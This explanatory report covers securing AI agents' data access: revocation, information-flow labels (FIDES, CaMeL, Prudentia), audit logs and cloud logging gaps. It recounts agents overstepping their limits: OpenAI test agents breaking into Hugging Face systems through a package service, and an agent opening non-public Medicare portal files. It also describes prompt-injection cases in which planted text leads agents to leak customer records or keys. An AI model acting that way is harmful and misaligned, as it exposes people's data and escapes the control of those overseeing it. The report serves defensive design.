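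The number of cases grows quickly. Take a company and a chain of three agents, each of which received its access from the one before. There could be three additional grants that skip a link: from the company to the second agent, from the company to the third, and from the first agent to the third. Any combination of these leaves current access unchanged, which makes 2³ = 8 different states. With *N* agents, there are at least

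2<sup>*N*(*N*−1)/2</sup>

states for each right. For 40 agents, the exponent is 780, so the system must keep at least 780 yes-or-no facts. They would fit in less than 100 bytes, so storage is hardly the problem. The system has to keep these facts correct as grants change, and a summary of who currently has access leaves them out.

The experiments tested whether language models could do this work. Each test paired two invented histories with the same current permissions, later revocation and final question, but opposite correct answers. A model scored only if it got both right, so always answering "allow" scored zero.

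In one experiment, two models from the Qwen and Gemma families read the events in batches and kept updated notes of up to 1,024 tokens (pieces of words). They were then given a new revocation and had to determine whether an agent still had access. For comparison, they also answered using the full history and using an exact record of the grants.

| Information available | Qwen, pairs correct | Gemma, pairs correct |
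|---|---|---|
| The model's own notes | 57 of 96 | 61 of 96 |
| Full history | 90 of 96 | 86 of 96 |
| Exact record of grants | 94 of 96 | 88 of 96 |

The exact record fitted within the same limit every time, so lack of space doesn't explain the poor notes. Some notes omitted a grant that another grant depended on. In other cases the model answered wrongly even though its notes were good enough. In the tests with expiring grants, 30 of Gemma's 32 pairs of notes passed a set of checks, but Gemma answered only 15 of those 30 pairs correctly. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the instructions described the exact record as complete but warned the models that their notes might have gaps.

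Another experiment gave four models a short extract of the events that left out information they needed. Each model got between 0 and 2 of 16 pairs right, but got 15 or 16 when trusted software also supplied the correct current decision. This shows that the models could use a reliable answer, but not that they could have worked it out themselves.

A separate pair of runs, each with 128 episodes, tested enforcement. Qwen attempted eight unauthorised operations in each run. All eight went ahead when the permission check was only advisory, and none did when the check could block them, even though Qwen's judgement was no better. The episodes were synthetic and covered few models, but the results reasonably support keeping grants in a registry outside the model and applying them at an enforcement point, regardless of whether the agent recalls that it "still has access".

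The company needs similar records for copies, showing which grants supported each one. Suppose the report agent has read October's tickets under a grant that is later revoked. Its copies become unauthorised only if it has no other grant that covers those tickets, such as one for the whole year. Without a record of the grants, the company cannot tell which copies to delete.

### What "revoked" should promise for data

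A company can reasonably promise that, after a stated delay, no enforcement point will release new data under a revoked grant. That promise should cover queued exports, delegated access and every route to the same record. Limiting how the agent uses, releases and keeps data it has already read requires separate enforcement, for example at the memory store, the outgoing mail service and the file store that holds drafts.

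How strict these limits should be depends on why the administrator revoked the grant:

| Reason | What to do with data already read |
|---|---|
| The task has finished | keep the approved report and delete the working copies |
| The grant was too broad | hold back drafts, trace copies and delete those that no other grant covers |
| The agent may be compromised | end its sessions, isolate its memory and output, and replace any passwords it read |
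| A customer has withdrawn consent | find that customer's data across all agents, and delete what the company has no other lawful basis to keep |

AIAM-1 requires each revocation to include a reason, which the registry could use to start the right procedure. The reason would have to be one of a few fixed codes, because software can't reliably act on free text.

The registry should also record the end of access separately from the removal of copies. For the 400 complaints, it might show that reads stopped at 10:06, that the agent's session and memory had been cleared by 10:20, and that one summary remains in the head of support's inbox. An administrator who saw only "revoked" might assume that the summary had been deleted too.

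## What happens when permitted reads are combined with permitted actions?

In AIAM-1's main example of this problem, an agent has one grant to read the customer database and another to send messages through the company's internal notification service. A misleading text then causes the agent to try to pass customer records on. If it tries to send them to an outside server, the gateway blocks the request because the second grant covers only the internal service. But if it puts the records in an internal notification, both the read and the send pass their checks, because each is permitted and neither check compares the message with what the agent has just read. Everyone who receives the notification then sees customer data, including staff who don't have access to the database.

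AEGIS uses the term "composition" for a sequence of separately permitted operations that has an effect none of them has alone. Under its draft specification, an agent with permission for A and permission for B does not automatically have permission for A followed by B. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, gives an example from practice, a coding agent that could read local files and run certain network commands without asking. Both permissions were useful for programming, but together they let the agent send stored keys off the developer's machine.

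### AIAM-1's three remedies

AIAM-1 requires an implementer to provide at least one of three mechanisms. One is to turn combinations into registry entries. Moving data from a database to an outside address, for example, would be a separate capability that needs its own grant. A full list of combinations soon becomes too long to maintain. A registry with 50 capabilities has

50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225

pairs, or 2,450 if the order matters, as it does here, since a notification sent before the read cannot contain the records. There are also 19,600 possible sets of three. An administrator could save work by looking only at what each agent holds. An agent with three reads and two ways of sending has just six read-then-send pairs. AIAM-1 leaves it to a later version to decide whether the registry should check for such pairs when it issues a grant.

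Even a short list would not show what a message contains. The ticket report itself requires the agent to read customer data and then send a message. A grant for that combination would let the agent email the monthly counts, but also every customer's name.

The gateway can also check each request against the agent's recent actions. This would catch the notification, because the agent has just read customer records. It might also flag a later notification about a broken printer. AIAM-1 requires the check to cover at least the current session and only encourages a longer period. An agent that saves the records to its memory on Monday and sends them in a new session on Tuesday would therefore pass the minimum check.

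The remaining option is for the agent to declare which earlier actions each request depends on. In the draft's worked example, the misled agent declares that its notification depends on the database read, so the gateway detects the pattern and asks a human. This is a weak safeguard, because an agent following someone else's instructions may omit the declaration. The gateway's own log would be more reliable, but it shows only that the read came before the notification, not whether the notification used the data.

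### Is permission to read the wrong unit?

These difficulties support a serious objection to governing reads through grants at all. If an agent opens a customer's record and the content goes no further, the customer has lost nothing. The harm comes when the data reaches someone who should not have it, and a read grant doesn't control where the data goes. The administrator has to approve or refuse the read in advance, for every use the agent might later make of the data. Refusing it prevents legitimate work, while approving it permits the read for both the monthly count and the notification to the whole staff. A narrower grant doesn't help if both need the same rows. The company should therefore decide where each piece of data may go and enforce that decision wherever data can leave, and if it could do this perfectly, it could let the agent read everything.

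*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* provides some evidence for this view. It examines eleven real attacks on agents and finds a failure to control the flow of information in all of them, but excessive permissions in only six according to its summary table, or seven according to its discussion. The researchers chose and classified the cases themselves, so these numbers do not show how common each failure is. But at least four of the attacks apparently did not depend on the agent having more access than it needed.

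### Labels, joins and checks

The alternative is information-flow control, a set of rules that follow data after an agent has read it and limit where it may go. Every piece of data carries a label, which can simply be the set of people who may read it. When the agent makes something new from several sources, the result gets a label that combines theirs, known as their join. For sets of readers, the join is the intersection, because only people who may read all the sources should see a text based on all of them. If *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>n</sub> are the sources that influenced a message *m*, then

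readers(*m*) = readers(*x*<sub>1</sub>) ∩ … ∩ readers(*x*<sub>n</sub>),

and the agent may send *m* to a group of recipients *R* only if *R* ⊆ readers(*m*).

Suppose the report agent works through three sources in this order:

| Source | Who may read it | Who may read a text based on everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| October's tickets | head of support, clerk, product manager | head of support, clerk, product manager |
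| Contract 4471 | head of support, sales manager | head of support |
| Mail from the legal department | head of support, company lawyer | head of support |

The agent can send its report to the head of support. If she asks it to copy in the product manager, the check fails because he isn't allowed to read the contract or the legal mail.

AIAM-1's notification fails the same check if the service reaches anyone who isn't allowed to read the customer records. Nobody has to foresee that combination, because each tool has its own rules. It needs one for labelling its results and, if it sends data, another for identifying the recipients. Fifty tools need at most 100 rules, which cover sequences of tool calls of any length.

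The check also catches honest mistakes. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to answer his mail. Priya's message contains unpublished sales figures, and Marco's asks about them. A reply based on both messages has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent may not send it to Marco on its own.

A second label records integrity, which is how far the system can trust the data. Anything derived from an untrusted source, such as a customer's complaint, is also untrusted, and a rule can prevent it from influencing a payment or deletion. These ideas are much older than AI agents. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, trace the confidentiality rule to Bell and LaPadula's work in 1973 and the theory of combining labels to Denning's 1976 paper.

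### How FIDES and CaMeL apply labels to agents

If an agent took on the label of everything it read, a single complaint would make its whole context untrusted and block many of its later actions. FIDES, a system that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, developed at Microsoft, avoids this where it can by hiding data from the model:

1. A tool returns a result with its labels.
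2. If the result would make the context's label more restrictive, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
3. The model can pass the variable to another tool without seeing the content.
4. If it needs to know something about the content, it can ask a second, "quarantined" language model, which has no tools and must answer in a fixed format.
5. If that is not enough, the model can open the variable, and its context then takes on the variable's label.
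6. Before any consequential tool call, a policy engine outside the model checks the labels and refuses the call if they violate the tool's policy.

The report agent could forward a file of complaints to the head of support without opening the variable. But to find the worst complaints, it would have to query the second model or read them itself. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), which proposes a rival system called FlowSeal, claims that a language model performs all of FIDES's policy enforcement. That conflicts with the design Costa and colleagues describe, in which the model proposes calls and the policy engine decides whether to allow them.

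CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, separates planning from data more strictly. As Girrens and Wang describe it, one model turns the user's request into a program and never sees what the tools return. A quarantined model interprets untrusted text but cannot change the program. Each value carries tags that record where it came from and who may receive it, and every tool call must satisfy a policy on those tags. (CaMeL's developers call the tags "capabilities", which adds yet another sense of the word.)

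For the ticket report, the program might fetch October's tickets, count them by product, have the second model summarise the longest complaints, and mail the result to the head of support. A request in a complaint to send Bob a copy cannot add a line to this program. But if a complaint mentions an earlier dispute, the agent can't look up that dispute unless the program already includes that step.

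Prudentia, the successor to FIDES, has a weaker sending rule than the check in the previous section. It allows a message if every recipient may read the data, or if nothing untrusted influenced the decision to send it (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*). The second condition keeps outsiders from triggering a leak, but an agent that has read only trusted files can still mail a confidential one to the wrong colleague. A company that also wants to prevent such mistakes should always check the recipients and require someone to authorise any exception.

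These designs have begun to reach products. In May, Microsoft (2026) announced FIDES as an experimental feature of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. GitHub's command-line coding assistant also has experimental support, which does not yet cover all tools.

### Early results and later ones

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in 2025 on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks where some of the data contains planted instructions. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped all the attacks. With policies enforced, it completed 8 per cent more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16 per cent more when both used the reasoning model o1. However, Kolluri and colleagues report that FIDES and CaMeL completed up to 30 per cent fewer tasks than agents with no flow rules. The models in those tests are now well out of date.

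Kolluri and colleagues consider that comparison unfair, because agents without flow rules usually ask for human approval before doing anything consequential. They therefore counted the approvals each system would need. Prudentia, which they built on FIDES, shows the model which policies apply and makes it plan before it opens a variable. It can also prompt the user to endorse untrusted data, which is then treated as trusted. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions.

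With OpenAI's o3-mini, the results on AgentDojo were:

| System | Approvals needed | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Basic agent with flow rules | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

Prudentia needed only slightly fewer approvals than FIDES here. With o4-mini, it needed about half as many (19.2 against 36.8) but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2 per cent against 75.7). The counts cover only completed tasks and assume that a user would approve every harmless action, so they don't measure how carefully real people decide. Endorsement also puts more risk on a single decision. If the user overlooks a planted instruction in the mail, the agent may carry it out along with all ten tasks, without asking again.

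In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 21 messaging tasks with four more recent models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.4. CaMeL completed 61 of the 84 runs without attacks when its flow rules were off and 20 when they were on. Their own system, ELBA, completed 64 with the rules off and 37 with them on. In ELBA, the agent writes its actions as a program in a language that can enforce flow rules. Unlike in CaMeL, the agent can write further programs after seeing data.

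All four models resisted every planted instruction even without flow rules, so the rules' only effect on the standard test was that the agents completed fewer tasks. To see what would happen if a model were misled, Zhou and colleagues forced part of the agent to follow the planted instructions. Between 114 and 310 of 735 attacks then succeeded without flow rules, depending on the model, and none succeeded with the rules on.

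Girrens and Wang found a similar drawback with their system, SPA, using the small model GPT-5.4 nano. Turning on flow control reduced completed tasks from 53.0 to 29.0 per cent and prevented the only four attacks, out of 949 attempts, that succeeded without it. Flow control rejected most of the lost tasks because they needed untrusted data for a sensitive action, such as paying the amount on an invoice. However, SPA closes the gap in AIAM-1's session rule because it stores labels with results, so data from Monday keeps its restrictions when the agent uses it on Tuesday.

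### Why labels are hard to track through a language model

In an ordinary program, the line `total = may + june` shows which values the total depends on. A language model processes its whole context together, so any part of it may influence any sentence the model writes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concludes that, for now, a system can only assume that the output depends on every input. If the report agent has contract 4471 in its context, everything it writes gets the contract's label, even a sentence about late deliveries.

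Searching the outgoing text for names and figures from the contract would be less restrictive, but it would miss paraphrases such as "our largest hospital customer", which identifies a company without naming it. The agent might also leave a customer out of the report because the contract forbids publicity, and a reader who expected to see that customer could guess why. FlowSeal therefore gives its checker both the text of the message and every record that may have influenced it.

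Several methods try to measure influence instead of assuming it. One removes an input and checks whether the agent's actions change. *GIF* (2026) calculates how sensitive the model's output is to small changes in each input and derives a limit on how much information could have passed through. If it can certify that nothing from the contract reached a sentence, that sentence doesn't need the contract's label. The guarantee is only local, so it may not hold for a very different input. A system that relies on such measurements also replaces a rule that is always too cautious with an estimate that can be wrong.

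Designers must also decide how much data each label covers. Microsoft's prototype can label individual fields in a tool's result, but GitHub's server uses one label for the whole result. It labels everything from a private repository as private and trusted, although a private file may contain text that someone copied from outside.

### Label creep

Under the cautious rule, each output inherits the labels of its inputs, so restrictive labels spread to more and more data, which is called label creep. For example, the report agent might read one legal mail, save a note, and use that note to plan the next report. The new report then has the legal mail's restrictions, even if it contains only ticket counts. When agents share their work, the restrictions spread to the other agents too.

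In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this spread without a language model. Their main experiments used 1,000 randomly generated tasks, each with 20 tool calls, some of which depended on the results of others. They marked some calls as sensitive and divided the calls among agents. An agent that received sensitive data kept the sensitive label for the rest of the task. They measured loss as the share of calls that either introduced sensitive data or ran under a sensitive label.

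They compared ten ways of connecting five agents, including a ring, a star with a coordinator in the middle, and a mesh in which every agent can contact every other. Suppose the agent that reads contracts sends a result to the agent that writes the report. In a star, the result passes through the coordinator, which is then labeled sensitive and passes that label on with everything it forwards. In a mesh, the result goes straight to the writer.

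Loss was therefore lower in systems with a higher density, which is the share of possible direct links that exist. The rank correlation between density and loss was −0.96, where −1 would mean that every denser system had a smaller loss. This correlation covers only nine systems and measures how consistent the ordering was, not how much density helps. With four sensitive calls, the star's loss was about 5 percentage points higher than an ideal arrangement's, and the ring's was about 3 points higher. But four sensitive calls out of 20 are already 20 per cent, however the company connects its agents.

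Using more agents also reduced the loss, because each had its own context, but a mesh of 20 agents has 190 links to monitor, compared with ten in a mesh of five. Giving the sensitive tools to a few specialised agents reduced the loss without adding links. None of these changes eliminated the loss, and some remained even in the ideal arrangement. Gregory and colleagues conclude that system design alone cannot prevent it, so a system also needs a safe way to remove labels.

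The simulation probably overstates how many calls would be lost in practice, because it counts every call under a sensitive label as lost, whether or not a policy would block it. For example, the report agent can work under the strictest label in the company and still mail its report to the head of support. The conclusion about design is more reliable, because it follows from the rule that labels can only become stricter.

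### Who may remove a restriction?

Declassification is a deliberate decision to let more people read something than its label allows. A fixed rule can handle routine cases. For example, a trusted program could count tickets by product directly from the table and label the counts as readable by all staff, if each group is large enough that its count doesn't expose individual customers. If the agent writes the same numbers after reading the complaints, the numbers should keep the stricter label, because nobody has checked that they are just counts.

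FIDES records the type of each answer from a quarantined model, so a policy can also relax the label on short answers, since a yes or no reveals very little. But many such answers together can reveal a lot. Six yes-or-no questions can distinguish 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 cases, enough to identify one of 40 customers.

Other cases need a person to decide. Kolluri and colleagues let users endorse untrusted data but not declassify confidential data, because whether a release is appropriate depends on the situation. Their agent instead asks the user about each message. Under Microsoft's sample policy for a chat channel, the user is also asked about each message when the context is untrusted, and is shown a list of the people who would gain access.

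Both designs put the question to the agent's user, who may not have the authority to answer it. Alex may read Priya's sales figures, but that does not entitle him to show them to Marco. Whoever controls read access to the source should decide. If a report draws on a contract and a legal mail, both the sales and the legal departments should agree before the product manager receives it. The agent can ask for a release, but neither the agent nor any text it reads should be able to grant one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that a digital signature proves where a document came from, not that it is safe, so a signature alone should not remove a restriction.

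### What read grants still do

A company still needs read grants, even though they cannot control where data goes next, because flow rules depend on correct labels. If somebody has mistakenly marked a confidential contract as readable by all staff, the flow check would let the agent send it to anyone in the company. A read grant that did not include contracts would prevent this by stopping the agent from reading the contract.

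When an agent uses a rented model, reading a file also discloses it to the model's provider. A complete set of flow rules would therefore have to treat the provider as a recipient and check each file before the model sees it, which amounts to a read permission.

Access control and flow control can also both fail to block a route. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face during internal tests. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that the agents had used a shared service that fetches software packages to communicate between separate test environments and to reach the internet. The service gave them more network access than they needed, a failure of access control. It also let information pass between environments that were meant to be isolated, a failure of flow control. The paper recommends adding flow labels on top of narrow access.

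Narrow grants also mean that flow rules block fewer of an agent's actions, because the agent cannot pick up a restrictive label from a file it never reads. The company could divide the monthly report between two agents. One would read only products and dates, and could send its counts to both the product manager and the head of support. The other would read the complaints and contracts, and the flow check would let it send its notes only to the head of support.

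## What must the audit record of a read show?

A read leaves the data unchanged, so unless the agent repeats what it read, the log may be the only evidence of the read. If an agent deletes a ticket by mistake, anyone who compares last night's backup with the live table will find the difference. If it changes an invoice, the customer may complain about the amount. But contract 4471 is the same after the report agent opens it, so a comparison with the backup reveals nothing. Some file systems store when somebody last opened a file, but not who it was, and the next read overwrites the time.

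A gap in the log does more harm for reads than for writes. An investigator who finds no entry for a deleted ticket can still see that the ticket is gone and keep looking. If the log is missing the entry for a read, the investigator will probably conclude that nobody read the file.

### A record for the ticket report

On 1 October, the report agent counts September's tickets by product. A full audit record of that query might look like this:

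| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Request | number 88213, 1 October, 06:04 |
| Agent and user | the report agent, for the head of support |
| Grant | identifier of the grant for the ticket table |
| Policy | version and hash of the rules, version of the evaluator |
| Declared purpose | Reporting, set by the scheduler |
| Query | count tickets by product, previous month |
| Resources resolved | ticket table; product and date columns; 3,180 rows from September |
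| Returned | 12 rows; fields "product" and "count" |
| Label | internal |
| Decision | allowed, at most 50 rows |

The gateway can record most of this before the query runs, but it can record which rows and fields were returned only afterwards. It should write one entry for the decision and another when it releases the data. Similarly, long operations in BigQuery, Google's large-scale database, usually produce one entry at the start and one at the end, according to Google Cloud's *BigQuery audit logs overview*. If the second entry is missing because of a crash, an investigator should assume that the agent may have received the data.

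Many logs keep much less, often just the tool's name or the text of the query. That limits the questions an investigator can answer:

| Question | Tool name | Query text | Full record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which table did the agent read? | no | usually | yes |
| Did it see customers' names? | no | only if the columns are still the same | yes |
| Did it see one particular complaint? | no | only if the data is still the same | yes, if the record lists the rows |
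| Who permitted the read? | no | no | yes |
| Did the gateway apply the right rule? | no | no | yes |
| Did the agent use the data for the declared purpose? | no | no | no |

Query text alone doesn't show what data a read returned, because that depends on the date and the state of the database when the query ran. If the support department added a column for health problems to the ticket table last week, a query for every column now returns that data too. "Previous month" means September on 1 October and October on 1 November. The text also doesn't show how much data the query returned.

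If a query returns individual complaints, the record should list their ticket numbers, so that the company can later tell a customer whether an agent saw her complaint. If the query only counts complaints, listing all 3,180 ticket numbers would be excessive. The record then needs only the query's condition and the version of the table, as long as the database can still reconstruct that version.

The log should also include refused requests. If a request is refused and a later request for similar data succeeds through another route, it may be an accident, but somebody should look at it.

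### What a hash chain proves

A log is only useful as evidence if nobody can quietly edit it. Tannenbaum (2026), in *AEGIS Claude Code Plugin*, the specification numbered RFC-0006, uses a hash chain to reveal edits. Each new record contains the hash of the one before it, a short code that no other record can feasibly match. If *c*<sub>i</sub> is the content of entry *i* and *H* is the hash function, the stored record is

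*r*<sub>i</sub> = (*c*<sub>i</sub>, *H*(*r*<sub>i−1</sub>)).

If someone changes entry 40 to show the canteen menu instead of contract 4471, the entry's hash will no longer match the one stored in entry 41, and anyone who recomputes the chain will notice.

A person who can rewrite the whole file can change an entry and recompute every hash from that point on, so the chain still has no mismatch. Deleting the last ten entries also leaves a valid chain. The company can guard against both by regularly sending the newest hash to a place where the log's administrators cannot change it. If an outside auditor received Monday's final hash on Monday night, the auditor could detect any change made to Monday's entries on Thursday.

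Tannenbaum plans to add HMAC codes, which depend on a secret key, in a later version. They would stop anyone without the key from recomputing the chain. They would not provide non-repudiation, though he expects them to. Non-repudiation means that whoever wrote a record cannot later deny it, and it requires a signature with a private key that only the writer holds. With HMAC, the same key creates and verifies the code, so everyone who can check a record could also have forged it.

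Agents that read several files at once can fork the hash chain by accident, because two calls can fetch the same "previous" hash and each add a record after it. Tannenbaum considers this unlikely with a single developer and leaves a file lock or counter to the next version. But parallel reads are normal for coding agents, and an auditor who often sees harmless forks will start to ignore them.

A hash chain cannot prove that every read is in the log. If the software never writes an entry for a read, the next record links to the one before it, and the chain still verifies.

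RFC-0006 describes the plug-in as intercepting all tool executions, but the plug-in's settings list only shell commands, writing and editing files, fetching web pages and controlling the computer. They omit Claude Code's built-in tool for reading files. Printing a contract with a shell command creates a log entry, but if the agent opens the same contract with the reading tool, the plug-in never runs, so it neither checks nor records the read.

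Even for a shell command, the plug-in writes its record before the command runs. The sample record contains the tool's name, the input text, the decision and who approved it, but nothing about the result. Tannenbaum rejected a check after execution as the only control because it would document actions without preventing any. That is a good reason to keep the earlier check, but for reads the plug-in also needs a check after execution.

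The sample record also labels capability CAP-002 as `shell.write`. In the same document's registry, CAP-002 is `shell.build` and `shell.write` is CAP-003, an error that hashing the record would not detect.

### How cloud services log reads

If the database or file store keeps its own log of reads, a company can compare it with the gateway's log to find missing entries. These are the reads that the store's log attributes to the agent's account but that don't appear in the gateway's log. If both logs include the request number, software can make this comparison every night.

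The two large cloud platforms often keep no record of a read. CloudTrail, the logging service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), separates management events, such as changing a security setting, from data events, such as opening a stored file. It logs management events by default, according to AWS's *Logging management events*. Customers have to switch on data events and pay extra for them, and the volume is often high, according to AWS's *Logging data events*. Data events also don't appear in CloudTrail's event history (AWS directs customers to separate log files), so an administrator who looks only there will see no file reads even after switching on data events.

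Google Cloud similarly separates logs of administrative changes from logs of data access. It always logs administrative changes, and its *Enable Data Access audit logs* page states that customers cannot turn this off. Data Access logs are off by default, except in BigQuery, because they can be large, according to the *Cloud Audit Logs overview*.

| | Administrative changes | Changes to stored data | Reads of stored data |
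|---|---|---|---|
| AWS CloudTrail | on | off | off |
| Google Cloud | on, cannot be disabled | off, except in BigQuery | off, except in BigQuery |

By default, CloudTrail does not record when a stored file is opened, replaced or deleted, because AWS counts all three as data events. Unlike the other two, opening a file leaves no other trace.

Google also produces no audit logs for resources that anyone can open without logging in, to protect users' identities. This makes sense for a public product manual, but if an administrator makes the customer file store public by mistake, the audit log will omit the reads that most need investigating.

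The charge for logging is small. AWS delivers the first copy of management events free and charges $0.10 per 100,000 data events. If a company has 40 agents and each makes 10,000 reads a day, that is 12 million events in a 30-day month, which cost

12,000,000 / 100,000 × $0.10 = $12.

The price of delivering audit records is no reason to leave reads out, although storage and analysis cost extra and having someone review the results probably costs more.

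*Information Sovereignty*, Article V of the AEGIS charter, claims that access to information is subject to "the same audit obligations" as any other action. Common practice doesn't meet this standard, since by default cloud services log administrative changes more fully than reads, and the AEGIS plug-in misses a whole route for reads. But the standard is also too weak. A short record of a deletion can be enough because the backup shows what the agent deleted. A record of a read has no backup to supply the missing details, so a company has to log reads in more detail than writes to give investigators equally good evidence.

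### The reads that Copilot did not log

Zack Korman of the security firm Pistachio found by chance that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes returned information from a file without leaving the expected entry in the customer's audit log. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* dates the discovery to 4 July 2025. Neowin's *Microsoft Copilot's quiet flaw exposes audit log failures* warned that a malicious employee could have used the fault to read sensitive files unnoticed.

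Korman reported the fault, and Microsoft fixed it in August. Microsoft rated it "important" but decided not to notify customers, according to Korman, whom Briefly's *Microsoft mum about M365 Copilot on-demand security bypass* quotes. Petri's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot Flaw Allowing Audit Log Evasion* calls the flaw critical, one step above Microsoft's rating.

The decision not to tell customers about the fault is hard to defend. The fix repaired the log from then on, but the earlier entries are still missing. A company that investigates a leak from June 2025 without knowing this may find no record of Copilot opening the file and wrongly rule Copilot out.

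*Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, notes that no specific harm had been reported. This is only mildly reassuring, because the flaw removed the evidence that would normally reveal such harm.

Logging faults are especially misleading when they always affect the same kind of read. Someone who opened a file ten times would almost certainly appear at least once in a log that randomly missed one read in ten, but would never appear if all ten reads used a route that the software doesn't log. Scheduled test reads of a harmless file, by every route that staff normally use, can find such gaps.

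Administrative logs can have gaps too. Datadog Security Labs found that some changes to agents in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, produced no log events, although Microsoft's documentation listed them as logged. Administrators can use the documentation to decide which events to test, but they still need to test whether those events are logged.

### The Medicare statistics portal

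On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. It was researching public spending on medicines as part of an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from government emails and messages tabled in parliament in November:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
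| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent gains access to the portal |
| by 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the access after reviewing past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's security team finds the email in a daily check of the inbox |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a vulnerability |

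Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) gives 11 August as the date of discovery. On that basis, OpenAI took 54 days to find the access and another 30 to report it. OpenAI attributed the 30-day delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It sent the report to an address for tips from the public, and the prime minister's office heard of the incident only nine days later.

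OpenAI told Information Age that the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). OpenAI's email to the agency also lists parts of internal program files and settings. The agent also created a small test file on the server, but the government still did not notice. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor.

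OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records. That finding is strong evidence if OpenAI's records contain the portal's complete responses, but much weaker if they contain only the agent's requests. A full log at the portal would have provided an independent check.

The government's systems had not detected the access, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that the investigation would examine why. The answer is not public. On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its rapid review but released neither the findings nor the report, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The portal may have logged the access without raising an alarm, or it may not have logged it at all, and each failure would need a different remedy.

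The agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Neither body could see the whole sequence in its own log. Only OpenAI's records could connect the failed request at the institute with the access to the portal, so whoever runs an agent should promptly review refusals and successes together.

OpenAI has since changed how it monitors tests. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in October that an alarm now goes off if a model uses the internet in an unexpected way. According to Infobae, he said the alarm let OpenAI report another improper access to the New South Wales state government within 48 hours of the access. This is OpenAI's own account of one case, but the improvement is plausible because it no longer has to wait for a review of old runs.

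Companies currently decide for themselves whether to report such incidents, as OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament. In *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, Jose quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the recommendations include mandatory reporting. The published text says only that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

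### How much to keep, and for how long

Records of the 12 million reads a month from the earlier example would take up about 12 gigabytes if each had 1,000 characters. If the company also stored everything the agents received, at an average of 50,000 characters per read, it would need another 600 gigabytes a month, and the log would contain a second copy of its most sensitive data.

It makes more sense to vary the detail of the records by classification label than to keep a random sample of them. For a public manual, an hourly count of reads is enough, while each read of a customer's file should have its own full record. A random sample would save space and could show how many files the agents open in a typical week, but an investigator usually wants to know about one file on one day, and a 1 per cent sample has a 99 per cent chance of missing any given read.

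The log can usually identify the data the agent read without copying it. Ticket numbers show which complaints the agent saw, and the text stays in the ticket table. The query can still be sensitive, for example if it contains a customer's name and an illness. The gateway can store such values separately, with stricter access than the rest of the record.

Replacing a returned value with its hash gives little protection if there are few possible values. A refund in whole dollars below 10,000 has only 10,000 possibilities, and a computer can hash them all in a fraction of a second to find the match. Using an HMAC instead, with a key that the log's readers do not have, prevents this.

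An agent that can read the log may learn what other sessions worked on, including any confidential text in their commands. Reading the log should therefore require a grant and leave a record, like reading any other data resource. The default registry in RFC-0006 stops the agent from writing to the log but has no rule against reading it.

The Medicare dates show why short retention is risky. If the portal had logged the access and deleted its logs after 90 days, the entries would have disappeared on 17 September, two days after the agency confirmed the vulnerability and before the prime minister's office knew about the incident. OpenAI could find the access in August only because it still had the records from June.

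Under privacy law, a company should not keep a log of who read a patient's file longer than necessary, because the log is itself personal data. But deleting a single record would break a hash chain, because the next record could no longer be checked. One solution is to keep the personal details in a separate store and put only a keyed hash of them in the chain. The company can then delete both the details and the key without breaking the chain.

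### Legal logging duties

The EU's AI Act requires providers to build high-risk AI systems that automatically record events throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and monitor the system after its release, and must help the organisation that uses it to supervise its operation. Both the provider and that organisation must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.

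The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The ticket report would not normally count as high-risk, but an agent that reads job applications and ranks the candidates would.

The Act does not generally require an entry for every read. However, if a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, its logs must show when each use began and ended, which reference database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. These fields are close to an audit record of a read, but they leave out the grant and the policy version.

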